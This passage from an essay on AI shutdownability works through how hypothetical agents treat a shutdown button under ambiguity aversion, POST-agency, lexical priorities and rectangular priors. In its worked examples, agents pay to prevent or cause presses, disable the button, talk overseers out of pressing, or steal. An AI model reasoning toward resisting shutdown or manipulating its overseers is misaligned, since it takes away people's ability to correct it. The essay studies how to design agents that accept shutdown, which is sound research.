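If the press probability is 0.5 under Leave and 0.05 under Prevent, the maxmin agent leaves the button alone and would need an extra payoff of 1.8 to interfere. Now suppose running is worth 1 rather than 0 in state 2. The agent then slightly prefers running, worth 3.7 overall, to shutdown, worth 3, but it still doesn't prevent a press, because Leave is worth 5.15 and Prevent about 3.9. The First Theorem rules out this combination when all six conditions hold.

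But the agent is not neutral about whether the button is pressed. If the press probability under Leave is 0.2, Leave is worth 3.8, and the agent will give up as much as 1.2 for a way of causing a press that raises the probability to 0.5. If the probability is 0.8, it will give up the same amount to lower it to 0.5. The agent can also reach 0.5 by randomising between actions. If Leave gives 0.2 and Cause gives 0.95, taking Cause 40 per cent of the time gives 0.5 overall. Overseers who expect to use the button rarely would therefore have an agent that sometimes tries to get itself switched off. The midpoint agent, by contrast, is neutral in this example.

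The hedge also fails if the press may be linked to the state, since the overseers might tend to press exactly when the current agent is the better one. If the agent can't rule out any such link, however strong, a press probability of 0.5 is worth 0 in the worst case, and the agent would give up almost 3 to make either running or shutdown certain. If it knows instead that the overseers choose the better model 80 per cent of the time, leaving the decision to them is worth 8 in either state. The agent then has a good reason to leave the button alone, but that reason is the overseers' judgement, as in the off-switch game.

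Whether the agent hedges also depends on when it works out its worst case. The agent above chooses an action by evaluating the whole gamble in advance. An agent that worked out its worst case separately for the case where the button is pressed and the case where it isn't would get 3 either way, so every action would be worth 3 and it would have no reason to hedge.

Better Chances would hold if shutdown had a fixed value, as it did when the agent's objective might be flawed. Certainty independence would then make the value of a gamble between running and shutdown rise or fall steadily with the chance of a press.

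### Preferences only between lives of the same length

Attitudes to ambiguity don't make an agent neutral, so we might drop a different condition. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes dropping Completeness. The agent would have preferences between many possible lives with the same number of steps before shutdown, but none between lives of different lengths. It would choose at random between a short life and a long one, however good or bad either was. The fact-discovering agent would then have no preference in any of its 36 pairs.

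In practice the agent chooses between lotteries. Thornley argues that a competent agent never gives any length of life a probability of zero, since no evidence could then change its mind, so Leave and Prevent each give some probability to both short and long lives. The second condition is roughly that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to make some of them more likely. Together with a version of the first condition for lotteries, this implies what Thornley calls Neutrality, which means that the agent chooses one option over another if it is at least as good given each possible length of life and better given at least one, even if the other offers a much better chance of a long life.

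For example, an agent that wants only paperclips can allow shutdown, which gives it 1 paperclip now and a 0.1 chance of surviving to make 2 more. Or it can resist, which uses up the first paperclip but raises the chance of surviving to 0.9. The expected total is 1.2 paperclips if it allows shutdown and 1.8 if it resists, so an expected-utility agent resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each time it could be shut down. It allows shutdown because that gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 if it is shut down early, and 3 rather than 2 if it isn't.

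These comparisons don't use the probability of a press, so it makes no difference whether that probability is ambiguous. In the main example, where a maxmin agent would pay up to 3.5 for Prevent, a neutral agent would refuse to pay anything, whether the range under Leave were 0.1 to 0.4 or 0 to 1. It would not pay to hedge either. If the press is independent of the state, Leave and Cause are equally good given each length of life, so any cost rules out Cause. (These two applications are new.)

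The guarantee holds only if resisting shutdown has some downside for the agent. Thornley thinks it almost always will, but describes an exception in which an agent builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. Having several buttons would solve this problem.

Recklessness is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 legally or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it survives the next step. Stealing makes shutdown 99 per cent likely, while honest work makes it 1 per cent likely. The neutral agent steals, because stealing yields $2 rather than $1 if it is shut down and $102 rather than $101 if it survives. Thornley replies that the overseers can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. This is reasonable for petty theft, but less reassuring if the first reckless act does irreversible damage.

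A neutral agent may also try to raise the average value of its long lives by changing the circumstances in which it survives. In Thornley's example, the agent has an even chance of a long life with a poor final step. Otherwise, it could gain much more but will probably be shut down first. If it builds a robot in advance that resists shutdown only in the second case, the average value of its long lives rises from 2.5 to about 3.3. If it waited to see which case it was in, it would no longer want to give up anything to resist shutdown. The danger therefore depends on whether the agent can commit itself beforehand, which Thornley expects to require a significant sacrifice.

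Training might be fairly simple. Thornley and coauthors found that reducing an agent's reward when it repeatedly chose lives of the same length worked well in simple reinforcement-learning agents. No comparable method exists for training an agent with a hedge, because its behaviour depends on the probability of a button press staying near one half.

### Giving shutdown instructions absolute priority

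Benavoli and colleagues keep the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete, but let its preference about shutdown depend on what it has been told. The agent should prefer shutting down or carrying on, whichever it has been told to do. They also require its preferences about shutdown to be independent of its preferences about its task, which makes its utility a sum of two parts. They prove that the agent can then obey both instructions in every case only if the value of shutdown changes with the instruction.

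One way to make an agent obey an instruction is to add a bonus for obeying. If the bonus is 10, the agent disobeys when disobeying would gain it 11 on one task, or 4 on each of three tasks. No finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks, and an infinite bonus would make all obedient options equally good. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use lexical priority, in which the agent first compares options by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties. No gain on the task can then make up for disobedience, which violates continuity, one of the axioms for maxmin expected utility.

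Lexical priority alone does not avoid Thornley's theorems, since none of them assumes continuity. Letting the instruction reverse the agent's preference is what avoids them. For a single task with a finite list of options, a large enough finite bonus produces the same ranking as lexical priority.

The model also assumes that the agent cannot influence the instruction it receives. An agent that could do so would obey equally well whether told to carry on or to shut down, so its preference between the two instructions would depend on its task. If it achieved more by running, it would prefer not to be told to stop, and it could talk its overseers out of pressing the button without ever disobeying them, unless its top priority also forbids that.

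Absolute priorities also cause problems under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues point out that if "do not kill" has absolute priority, a robot may refuse to drive anywhere, because every journey has some chance of killing someone. They think shutdown is easier, since the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as they do by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. But an agent that ranks actions first by the probability that it will obey would give up all its useful work to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of missing the signal to one in two million, which a maximin agent would at least not do.

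Benavoli and colleagues leave how to build such an agent to future work. They warn against learning the whole utility function from people's choices, because if the data omit the instruction, the agent learns whichever preference about shutdown is more common and always applies it. They suggest building in the priority and learning only the task.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent a utility with five weighted parts. The part with the largest weight rewards the agent for waiting for the human rather than acting or switching itself off. The weights can stay finite because Nayebi limits how much the task can be worth. Nayebi proves that, with large enough gaps between the weights, the agent always waits in a one-round off-switch game, and that small errors in learning the five parts lead to only a small chance of failure.

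Rewarding the agent for waiting violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley considers this approach natural but doubts that anyone could verify the result. An agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference it met in training, or its aversion might be too weak when the opportunity is large enough. Nayebi agrees that data coverage and generalisation remain the main challenge. Ambiguity aversion makes it harder to instil a strong enough aversion to interfering, which has to outweigh the most the agent would give up to prevent shutdown. In the main example, an aversion worth 3 would stop the midpoint agent from interfering but not the maxmin agent.

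## How an ambiguity-averse agent abandons its plan about shutdown

The agents considered so far made a single choice about the shutdown button. An agent that works under supervision for a while has to plan ahead, and ambiguity aversion can make it abandon its plan. It may sincerely intend to obey a shutdown request and then refuse when the request comes, even though it has learned nothing that favours refusing. In a slightly different situation, the same agent plans to refuse and then obeys. Economists know this kind of reversal from a version of Ellsberg's urn in which people learn about the ball in two stages. The application to shutdown and the calculations of what the agent would give up are new.

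### The request removes a hedge

Suppose a monitoring system watches an agent during a job, and the overseers ask the agent to shut down whenever the system raises an alarm. There are three states:

- R: the agent is working properly, but the system raises a false alarm and the overseers ask it to shut down.
- B: the agent has a fault, and the overseers ask it to shut down.
- G: the agent is working properly, and no request comes.

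The agent gets 1 if it keeps running when it works properly or shuts down when it has a fault, and 0 otherwise. So it gets 1 in G without having to decide anything. If the overseers ask it to shut down, it gets 1 in B and 0 in R if it complies, and 0 in B and 1 in R if it keeps running.

Tests show that false alarms occur on exactly one job in three, so R has a probability of 1/3. Nobody knows how common faults are, so B and G share the other 2/3 in unknown proportion. These probabilities match those in Ellsberg's urn, with red balls for false alarms, black for faults and green in place of yellow.

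| Plan | Payoff in R | Payoff in B | Payoff in G | Worst case before the job | Worst case after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply if asked | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Continue if asked | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the job, a maxmin agent prefers the plan to comply. That plan yields a payoff in B and G, which have a combined probability of exactly 2/3 regardless of the split between them. The plan to continue yields a payoff in R and G, and G might have probability zero.

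Now the request arrives, which rules out G. The agent updates prior by prior, applying Bayes' rule to each distribution in its set. If b is the prior probability of a fault, the probability of a fault given the request is

b / (b + 1/3)

As b rises from 0 to 2/3, the probability that the alarm is genuine also rises from 0 to 2/3, and the probability that it is false falls from 1 to 1/3. The worst-case value of complying is now 0 and that of continuing is 1/3, so the agent continues.

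Before the shutdown request, the possibility of an uneventful job (G) offset the agent's uncertainty about a fault (B). If faults were rare, uneventful jobs were common, so the plan to comply had good prospects either way. Once the request arrives, G no longer offsets that uncertainty, and the agent has to judge complying only by the chance of a fault.

The request doesn't change the odds of a fault against a false alarm under any prior, so an expected-utility agent would keep its plan. With a single value of b, complying beats continuing by b − 1/3 before the job and by (b − 1/3)/(b + 1/3) after the request, and these differences always have the same sign. The ambiguity-averse agent reverses its plan because it judges each option by the worst of several priors. Before the job, the worst prior for continuing has b at 2/3. After the request, the worst prior for complying has b at 0, which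 didn't lower the expected value of complying while G was possible.

A committee can reverse itself in the same way even if each member is consistent. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020) describe a board of climate scientists that adopts a policy if all its members favour it, and otherwise follows its most pessimistic member. They warn that such a board may regret its decision when new information arrives.

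### When the reversal occurs

The agent changes its mind even if it is less uncertain about b. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a version of the urn in which the equivalent of b ranges only from 1/4 to 5/12. With that range, after the request, continuing is worth 4/9 in the worst case and complying is worth 3/7, so the agent still changes its mind, but by a small margin. Any range centred on 1/3 has this effect.

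An agent plans to comply with shutdown if its range of probabilities for a fault reaches above 1/3. It abandons that plan only if the lowest probability in the range multiplied by the highest is less than 1/9. An agent that puts the probability of a fault between 0.2 and 0.6 would comply when asked, because complying is worth 0.375 in the worst case and continuing is worth about 0.357. Overseers could therefore make the agent more reliable by showing it that faults are not extremely rare. When the agent was sure that running was better, evidence about the favourable end of its range did not affect its choice.

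The agent's options matter too. If it could toss a coin after the request, it would comply half the time, since that guarantees it 1/2 whether or not it has a fault. This is still a departure from its plan, but a smaller one. (The rest of the section assumes that it can't randomise.)

Wald's maximin avoids the reversal because it doesn't favor either plan. Both plans have a worst-case payoff of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them both before the job and after the request.

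Other ways of updating don't remove the difficulty as long as the agent ignores what can no longer happen. Suppose the agent gets 0 instead of 1 if no request comes, perhaps because the customer always cancels those jobs. The plan to comply then has a positive payoff only in B and is worth 0 in the worst case, while the plan to continue has one only in R and is worth 1/3, so the agent plans to continue. But once the request has come, the same two states remain as in the original situation, with the same payoffs. An agent that considers only what can still happen must respond in the same way in both situations, so in one of them it breaks its plan. Hanany and Klibanoff make this argument about the urn, and conclude that no theory in which the agent reasons backwards from the last choice can reproduce Ellsberg's preferences in that case.

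Two principles conflict here. Dynamic consistency requires the agent to still prefer, when the time comes, the plan it preferred at the start. Consequentialism, as this literature uses the word, requires it to ignore what would have happened if the request had not come. Expected utility with Bayesian updating satisfies both. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, describes the theorist's choice as picking two of dynamic consistency, consequentialism, and unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity. Epstein and Schneider keep both principles by allowing only rectangular sets of priors, but the set in this example is not rectangular.

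### Agents that foresee the change and agents that don't

When an agent's preferences change predictably, what it does depends on how it deals with the change. Decision theorists distinguish three kinds of agent on this basis.

A naive agent doesn't foresee the change. It intends to comply, sees no need to bind itself, and continues when the request comes. Siniscalchi rejects naivety as a theory of rational choice because it can lead an agent to choose something that is worse in every state. For example, suppose the agent can save its work before the job, which lowers its payoff by 0.05 but makes a shutdown after a false alarm worth 0.3 instead of 0. Saving raises the worst case of the plan to comply from 0.67 to 0.72, so the naive agent saves its work. After the request, it continues, because complying is worth 0.25 in the worst case and continuing about 0.28. It doesn't use the backup,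 and in every state it ends up 0.05 worse off than if it had planned to continue from the start and not saved its work.

A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and treats them as a constraint. It chooses "the best plan among those [s]he will actually follow", as the economist Robert Strotz put it in a passage Siniscalchi quotes. It would like to comply if asked to shut down, but knows that it won't, so its prospects are worth 1/3 in the worst case. They would be worth 2/3 if it could bind itself to comply. It would therefore give up as much as 1/3 in every state for a device that cuts its power when the alarm sounds. With a narrower range centred on 1/3, it would give up as much as half the range's width, which is 1/12 in Hanany and Klibanoff's version. If no such device is available, it continues when asked to shut down, as the naive agent does.

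A resolute agent foresees the change and keeps to its plan anyway. It complies, even though complying has the worse worst case by then. Hanany and Klibanoff trace the idea that earlier choices should influence later ones to the philosopher Edward McClennen and the economist Mark Machina. A resolute agent gives up consequentialism and needs an updating rule that accounts for the plan it made.

Overseers could not identify the trustworthy agent just by asking each one in advance whether it would obey a shutdown request. The naive and resolute agents would both sincerely say yes, while the sophisticated agent would say no or ask for the device.

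### The reversal can also go the other way

Now suppose good records show that a fault occurs on exactly one job in three, but false alarms are not well documented. The other two-thirds of jobs are either false alarms or uneventful, in unknown proportion. The payoffs are the same as before.

The plan to continue now succeeds in both states that share the unknown proportion, so it guarantees an expected value of 2/3. The plan to comply guarantees only 1/3, so the agent plans to continue. After the request, the probability of a fault is between 1/3 and 1. In the worst case, complying is then worth 1/3 and continuing is worth 0, so the agent complies.

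The sophisticated agent foresees this and disapproves. If it disabled the button before the job, it would keep running in every state, which is worth 2/3 in the worst case. So it would give up as much as 1/3 to disable a button that it would otherwise obey.

| Agent | False alarms documented: payment beforehand | False alarms documented: response to a request | Faults documented: payment beforehand | Faults documented: response to a request |
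|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | Continues | Nothing | Complies |
| Sophisticated | Up to 1/3 to bind itself to comply | Continues unless bound | Up to 1/3 to disable the button | Complies unless it has disabled the button |
| Resolute | Nothing | Complies | Nothing | Continues |

No agent in the table behaves well in both cases. The resolute agent obeys in one and resists in the other. The sophisticated agent's foresight leads it to help engineers install an automatic cut-off in one case and to work against them in the other. When faults are the documented state, a test that only sent shutdown requests would miss the problem, because the sophisticated agent would pass every time unless it could tamper with the button beforehand.

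Which case applies depends on the overseers' records. A firm that has tested its alarm thoroughly on healthy systems will know the false-alarm rate better than the fault rate. If it has a long history of faults but a new alarm, it will know the fault rate better. If a firm collected fault records for years and then replaced its well-tested alarm with a new one, a sophisticated agent that once wanted an automatic cut-off might start trying to disable its button.

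### Whether the reversal discredits ambiguity aversion

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue that this kind of behaviour counts against ambiguity aversion. If the ambiguity-averse choices in Ellsberg's examples are rational, they say, then it can also be rational to avoid information and to be swayed by sunk costs, which most economists would consider absurd. They think that people who see these implications should be embarrassed by their choices and reconsider them.

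The sophisticated agent does seem to avoid information. In the case where false alarms are documented, the agent could be offered a script that follows an instruction given now and responds to any request without telling the agent that one has come. The agent would instruct the script to comply. It would give up as much as 1/3 for this arrangement, apparently to stay ignorant.

Siniscalchi replies that the agent is giving something up to gain commitment. The script keeps the agent uninformed, but it also prevents the agent from changing its mind. If the agent could bind itself to a plan, the plan to comply would be worth 2/3 whether or not the agent heard about the request, so the agent would give up nothing just to stay uninformed. More generally, information can't harm an agent that can bind itself to any plan, as Iskandar found for maxmin agents.

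In the original urn problem, the information would be useless even to a consistent agent, and Siniscalchi considers this a weakness of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example. An amended version makes the information useful, and it fits a shutdown button well. Suppose the agent must decide whether to run or shut down in all three states, and gets 0 if it shuts down in G. If it never hears requests, it must either run in every state, which is worth 1/3 in the worst case, or shut down in every state, which is worth 0. If it hears requests and can bind itself, it runs unless asked to stop, which is worth 2/3. If it hears them and can't bind itself, it runs regardless of what it hears, which is again worth 1/3. Hearing requests is therefore worth 1/3 to an agent that can bind itself and nothing to one that can't. An agent that can't bind itself would have no reason to give anything up to repair a broken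 shutdown channel, even though it can see how useful the channel could be.

The two sides also disagree about whether it is reasonable to want to commit in advance. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that a smoker may reasonably throw away cigarettes to avoid temptation, because the urge to smoke has a physical cause that reflection can't remove. But a set of priors, they argue, is a mental construct, and people who dislike its consequences can change it. Siniscalchi answers that the theory is about people's preferences, not the formulas that represent them. In his view, if people still hold their preferences after thinking about them, an outsider who objects to the inconsistency is only expressing a taste for consistency.

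The charge about sunk costs applies to resolute agents. Suppose the agent gets 1 in G if it buys computing time before the job and 0 if it doesn't. If the time costs 0.3, the best plan is to buy it and comply if asked, which is worth about 0.37 in the worst case. If it costs 0.4, the best plan is to buy nothing and continue if asked, which is worth 0.33. Two resolute agents that faced different prices would therefore respond to the same request in opposite ways, although the computing time is useless to both once the request has come. (This adapts Al-Najjar and Weinstein's example of an investment that pays off if a yellow ball comes up.) Siniscalchi sees nothing illogical here, since an agent that keeps its plans has to let the past matter. But he shares some of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's unease, because such an agent may perceive different ambiguity after receiving the same information in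 two situations.

Hill (2020) argues that the standard treatments misstate dynamic consistency, and that a better statement of it removes the apparent conflict with departures from expected utility.

Siniscalchi seems right that the agent does not object to information itself, but the designer would still have an agent that gives something up to disable its shutdown button, for reasons a decision theorist might defend. Requiring preferences to survive reflection is also a demanding standard for an artificial agent, because its designers may not know whether it has reflected on them. Al-Najjar and Weinstein doubt that people who can plan for every contingency will stay ambiguity-averse once they notice their own inconsistency. If the same were true of a capable AI agent, it might drop the attitude to ambiguity that its designers had tested, and then respond differently to shutdown requests.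 On Siniscalchi's view, the agent could keep that attitude indefinitely.

### What people do in experiments

Experiments show that some people do make this reversal, though they can't settle which principle an agent ought to keep. Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, tested 90 people, nearly all of them students, in Mannheim. A bucket held 30 table tennis balls, 10 yellow and 20 blue or green in unknown proportion. Yellow corresponds to the documented false alarm, blue to the fault and green to the uneventful job. Subjects chose between a bet on yellow and a bet on blue, and between a bet on yellow or green and a bet on blue or green. They then made both choices again for the case in which they learned that the ball was not green. Each winning bet paid €4.

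Dominiak and colleagues left out 6 subjects who had no confidence in at least one of their choices, since they may have been indifferent. Of the remaining 84 subjects, 46 were ambiguity-averse in the first two choices. Under the design, these 46 could not satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Thirty-five violated only dynamic consistency, 6 violated only consequentialism, and 5 violated both. Of the 35, about 29 favoured yellow in both of the later choices, as an agent that updates prior by prior would. They had at first preferred blue or green, but dropped that preference on learning that the ball was not green, just as the agent drops its plan to comply.

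Random answers would also have satisfied consequentialism more often than dynamic consistency, because more combinations of answers count as consequentialist. Dominiak and colleagues therefore compared their results with random choice. Among subjects who were not neutral towards ambiguity, random choice would have produced 50 per cent consequentialist answers and 25 per cent dynamically consistent ones, whereas the actual figures were 79 and 12 per cent.

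These subjects said what they would choose if they learned something. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, instead gave 157 people in Rotterdam actual news. A bag held 100 odd-numbered and 100 even-numbered cards. Each group had 33 red cards and 67 that were blue or yellow. The split between blue and yellow was unknown but the same in both groups. Subjects named one colour to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even, for a prize of €10. Someone who chose blue for odd and yellow for even would win with exactly 67 of the 200 cards, whatever the split. Someone who chose red for both would win with 66. After the draw, the subjects learned whether the card was odd or even and chose a colour again. The news removed the hedge, because the number of blue cards among the odd cards alone is unknown.

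Twenty-two of the ambiguity-averse subjects had chosen a hedged plan. After the news, 17 of them switched to red and 4 kept their plan.

| Ambiguity-averse subjects | Dominiak and colleagues | Bleichrodt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 46 of 84 | 51 of 157 |
| Violated dynamic consistency | 87% | 47% |
| Violated consequentialism | 24% | 26% |

The lower rate of inconsistency in Rotterdam partly results from the experiment's design. Many ambiguity-averse subjects chose red for both odd and even cards from the start. This gave them slightly worse odds than the hedge, but it also meant they had no hedge to abandon. They then chose red again and so counted as dynamically consistent. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that these subjects took a mental shortcut, and calculate that without such choices only 17.6 per cent of the ambiguity-averse subjects would count as dynamically consistent.

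The results give a little evidence about whether people are embarrassed by their reversals. In Mannheim, all four questions were on one sheet, so the subjects who reversed themselves could see their earlier answers and did so anyway. But subjects who violated either principle lost more confidence between the first two answers and the last two than subjects who satisfied both, as we would expect if some of them felt uneasy. Nobody pointed out the inconsistency and asked them to reconsider, which would have tested Al-Najjar and Weinstein's claim more directly.

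Neither experiment shows how many people are naive, sophisticated or resolute. The subjects in Rotterdam didn't know that they would choose a second time, so they had no reason to predict what they would do. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest telling subjects in advance in a future experiment. Neither experiment let subjects pay to bind themselves to their first choice, which would have identified the sophisticated ones.

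## What rectangular sets of priors restore, and what they cost

An ambiguity-averse agent can plan to obey a shutdown request and then refuse it, because the worst case for a whole plan may differ from the worst case once the request has arrived. Epstein and Schneider worked out which sets of priors prevent such reversals, and call them rectangular. An agent with a rectangular set keeps to its plans, but it may plan to resist shutdown from the start, and it may be far more pessimistic about shutdown than its evidence warrants. The theorems below are published, but nobody appears to have applied them to shutdown, so the shutdown examples and their numbers are new.

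### The theorem

Epstein and Schneider consider an agent that gets news in stages, on a schedule it knows in advance, and has preferences over plans at every stage. They assume five axioms:

- Conditional preference: the agent cares only about what can still happen. This is consequentialism under another name.
- Multiple priors: at every stage, its preferences satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's six axioms.
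- Risk preference: its ranking of lotteries with known odds doesn't depend on the date or on the news.
- Dynamic consistency: if two plans are the same up to now, and the agent will like the first at least as much as the second whatever it learns next, then it likes the first at least as much now.
- Full support: the agent never treats anything it might learn as impossible.

To see what rectangular means, suppose the next piece of news is whether a shutdown request has come. Any prior then splits into three parts: the probability of a request, the probabilities of everything else given a request, and the probabilities of everything else given no request. A set of priors is rectangular if we can take each part from a different prior in the set, put the three together, and always get another member of the set. Savochkin and colleagues write this as

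M = all distributions α · p₁ + (1 − α) · p₂

where α is any probability of a request that the set allows, p₁ is any of its distributions given a request, and p₂ is any of its distributions given no request. With more than two stages, the same must hold at each one. A single prior always passes. A larger set fails if it leaves out some of the combinations, so the condition in effect requires the set to be big enough.

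According to the theorem, the five axioms hold if and only if the agent maximises its lowest expected discounted utility over a closed, convex, rectangular set of priors and updates each prior by Bayes' rule. Every prior in the set must give positive probability to everything the agent might learn. The axioms also make the set unique. So a maxmin agent that ignores what can no longer happen is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates every prior by Bayes' rule.

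Rectangularity works because it lets the agent find the worst case one piece at a time. The worst distribution after a request places no limits on the worst distribution after no request, or on the worst probability of a request. The agent can therefore start at the last stage and work backwards:

V(now) = u(now) + β × the minimum, over the one-step-ahead probabilities, of the expected value of V(next)

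Here u is the agent's utility at this stage and β is its discount factor. If one plan has a higher V(next) than another whatever the agent learns, it also has a higher V(now), so the agent has no reason to change its mind later.

As Epstein and Schneider acknowledge, Rakesh Sarin and Peter Wakker had already observed, in a less general setting, that a rectangular set implies dynamic consistency. The 2003 theorem adds the converse and the axioms. It also gives a method for building such sets. A designer can choose any range of probabilities for each next step, and exactly one rectangular set will have those ranges. Any set that isn't rectangular has a rectangular hull, which is the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

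### The shutdown request again

In the earlier request example, exactly one job in three has a false alarm. The rest either involve a fault or are uneventful, in unknown proportion. The agent gets 1 if it runs when it works properly or shuts down when it has a fault.

In the original set, the probability of a request ranges from 1/3, if there are no faults, to 1, if every job without a false alarm has a fault. The probability that a request is false falls from 1 to 1/3 over the same range. The hull contains every combination of these two probabilities, so the probability of a false alarm, which the tests had fixed at 1/3, can now be as low as 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 or as high as 1 × 1 = 1.

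| Documented rate | Plan | Worst case, original set | Worst case, hull | Worst case after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Comply if asked | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms | Continue if asked | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faults | Comply if asked | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Faults | Continue if asked | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

When false alarms are the documented state, the agent with the hull plans to continue and then continues. It is consistent because it intends to resist from the start. When faults are the documented state, it plans to comply and then complies. In both cases the hull changes the agent's plan but not its response to the request, because it leaves the one-step-ahead probabilities unchanged. This helps overseers somewhat, because if they ask the agent in advance, it will now tell them what it will actually do.

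Epstein and Schneider discuss the same difficulty with an urn in which the event corresponding to the fault has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2. Their theorem needs a range like this because the wider one above allows requests to be certain, which breaks the full-support axiom. With their numbers, the plan to comply is worth 2/3 under the original set and 4/9 under the hull, while the plan to continue is worth 1/2 under both, so the hull reverses the ranking that most people find natural in Ellsberg's urn. They conclude that consistency is possible for a maxmin agent, but that ambiguity makes it problematic in some settings. The problem arises when a natural choice depends on facts that the next piece of news doesn't settle. A bet that pays on both faults and uneventful jobs is an example, because the request alone doesn't reveal whether the agent has a fault.

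Overseers can avoid the problem if they keep the right records. Suppose the records show that requests arrive on 20 to 60 per cent of jobs, and separately that 60 to 90 per cent of requests are justified. If any rate in the first range can go with any rate in the second, the set is rectangular. Before the job, complying is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76 in the worst case and continuing is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46. After a request, they are worth 0.6 and 0.1, so the agent plans to comply and does. A firm that wants an obedient maxmin agent should therefore measure how often its requests are justified, which may be harder than measuring how often a healthy system sets off the alarm.

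### Whether the agent should accept the extra priors

The hull includes a prior under which every job is a false alarm, although the tests showed that only one in three is. It isn't obvious why an agent's decisions should depend on a probability that its own evidence rules out.

Epstein and Schneider answer that a set of priors can either list the probability laws that the agent considers possible or represent the agent's preferences, and that only the second kind of set reflects the agent's reasoning, including any backward induction. On this view, the agent with the hull works backwards from the request, and so chooses as if every alarm might be false without believing it.

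Ceron and Vergopoulos give this answer an axiomatic basis. In their example, an urn has equal numbers of red and yellow balls and equal numbers of blue and pink ones. A bet on blue or yellow wins with probability 1/2, since any shortage of blue balls means extra yellow ones. But suppose that before the bet is settled, the agent learns whether the ball is one of red and blue or one of yellow and pink. In either case, its chance of winning could then be anything from 0 to 1, so it will wish it had taken a sure 1/2. The hull lets the proportions within each of these two groups vary independently, so an agent that uses it values the bet at 0 from the start. Their consistency axiom requires the agent to follow the evidence on bets that the next piece of news will settle. Their caution axiom requires it to prefer those bets to more ambiguous ones unless the evidence supports the ambiguous bet after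 at least one piece of news. Together, the two axioms imply that the agent must use the hull.

Bastianello and colleagues construct the hull by adding experts to their pessimistic board. Each new expert combines one member's forecast of the news with other members' views about what the news would mean. In the request example, one such expert would believe that every job brings a request and that every request is false. These beliefs come from two different members, each of whom would reject the combination.

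A statistical version of the problem gives a reason to resist this. Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, compares two ways to decide with a set of priors. The agent can choose a complete plan before seeing the data, or wait for the data and then guard against the worst updated prior. The second method is equivalent to planning in advance with the set's rectangular hull. Lim argues that the hull enlarges the agent's beliefs in two ways, only one of which counts as caution. The first lets the uncertainty that no data could resolve vary with the data, which is acceptable because no evidence could contradict it. The second can introduce beliefs about the quantity of interest that the agent had ruled out.

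For example, suppose an official has to decide whether to approve a policy after seeing a study from another population. The policy's effect in the study population is −2 or 2 with equal probability, and its effect at home is within 1 of that. The official also believes that the effect at home averages zero. The study shows the right sign with probability p. Approving the policy whatever the study shows has an expected loss of 0 under every prior the official holds, but a worst-case expected loss of 2p − 1 under the hull. That loss rises from 0 when the study is no better than a coin toss to 1 when it is always right. The hull therefore distorts the evaluation more as the information improves, which is hard to defend as prudence.

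Lim therefore recommends deciding after the data only if the hull adds no such beliefs. This requires known probabilities for whatever the data can reveal and separate ranges for what they can't. The theorem also assumes that every prior gives the data the same probabilities, which isn't true of the shutdown requests. The objection still seems right in that case, because the overseers measured the false-alarm rate and taking the hull discards that measurement.

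### When the agent knows only the total chance of shutdown

The hull can make an agent much more averse to shutdown. Suppose an agent has a ten-step job worth 10 if it finishes and 0 if someone shuts it down first. It knows that the total chance of a press over the ten steps is at most 0.2, but nothing about the timing. Perhaps the firm has said that it cancels at most one job in five. In the worst case the agent finishes with probability 0.8, so the job is worth 8 and the agent would give up as much as 2 to make a press impossible.

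This set is not rectangular, and it leads the agent to reverse its plan. Suppose that halfway through the job, if the agent is still running, it can give up 1 unit of payoff to block any later press. Before the job starts, planning to block is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, because the whole 0.2 probability of a press might fall in the first half. Planning to leave the button alone is worth 8, so the agent prefers that. After five steps without a press, the whole 0.2 might still lie ahead. Leaving the button alone is still worth 8, but blocking is now worth 9, so the agent blocks.

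We form the hull by looking at each step separately. One prior in the set puts the entire 0.2 on step 1, another puts it on step 2, and so on, so an agent that has reached any given step may face a 0.2 chance of a press there. The hull includes a prior with that chance at every step. The worst-case probability of finishing is then 0.8^10, or about 0.11, and the worst-case chance of a press is about 0.89. The most the agent would give up for certain prevention rises from 2 to 8.9. It no longer reverses itself, because it plans from the start to interfere if it can. Halfway through, it would still give up as much as 6.7.

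The price now depends on how often the agent observes that it is still running, because it applies the full limit again each time. If the firm divided the same job into 20 steps, with the same total limit of 0.2, the price would be about 9.9. With a total limit of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the worst prior in the hull makes a press almost certain. These changes come only from the number of steps and the repeated limit, since nothing about the overseers has changed.

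Hansen and Sargent's models of robust control also use a set of priors that isn't rectangular, because they limit how far the true probabilities can differ from a reference model over the whole future. Epstein and Schneider suggest replacing this set with its rectangular hull. They could think of no intuitive choice that this would contradict, though they admitted they couldn't prove there was none. The limit on the total chance of shutdown provides such a choice, since most people would refuse to give up 8.9 out of 10 to prevent something they know has at most a one-in-five chance of happening.

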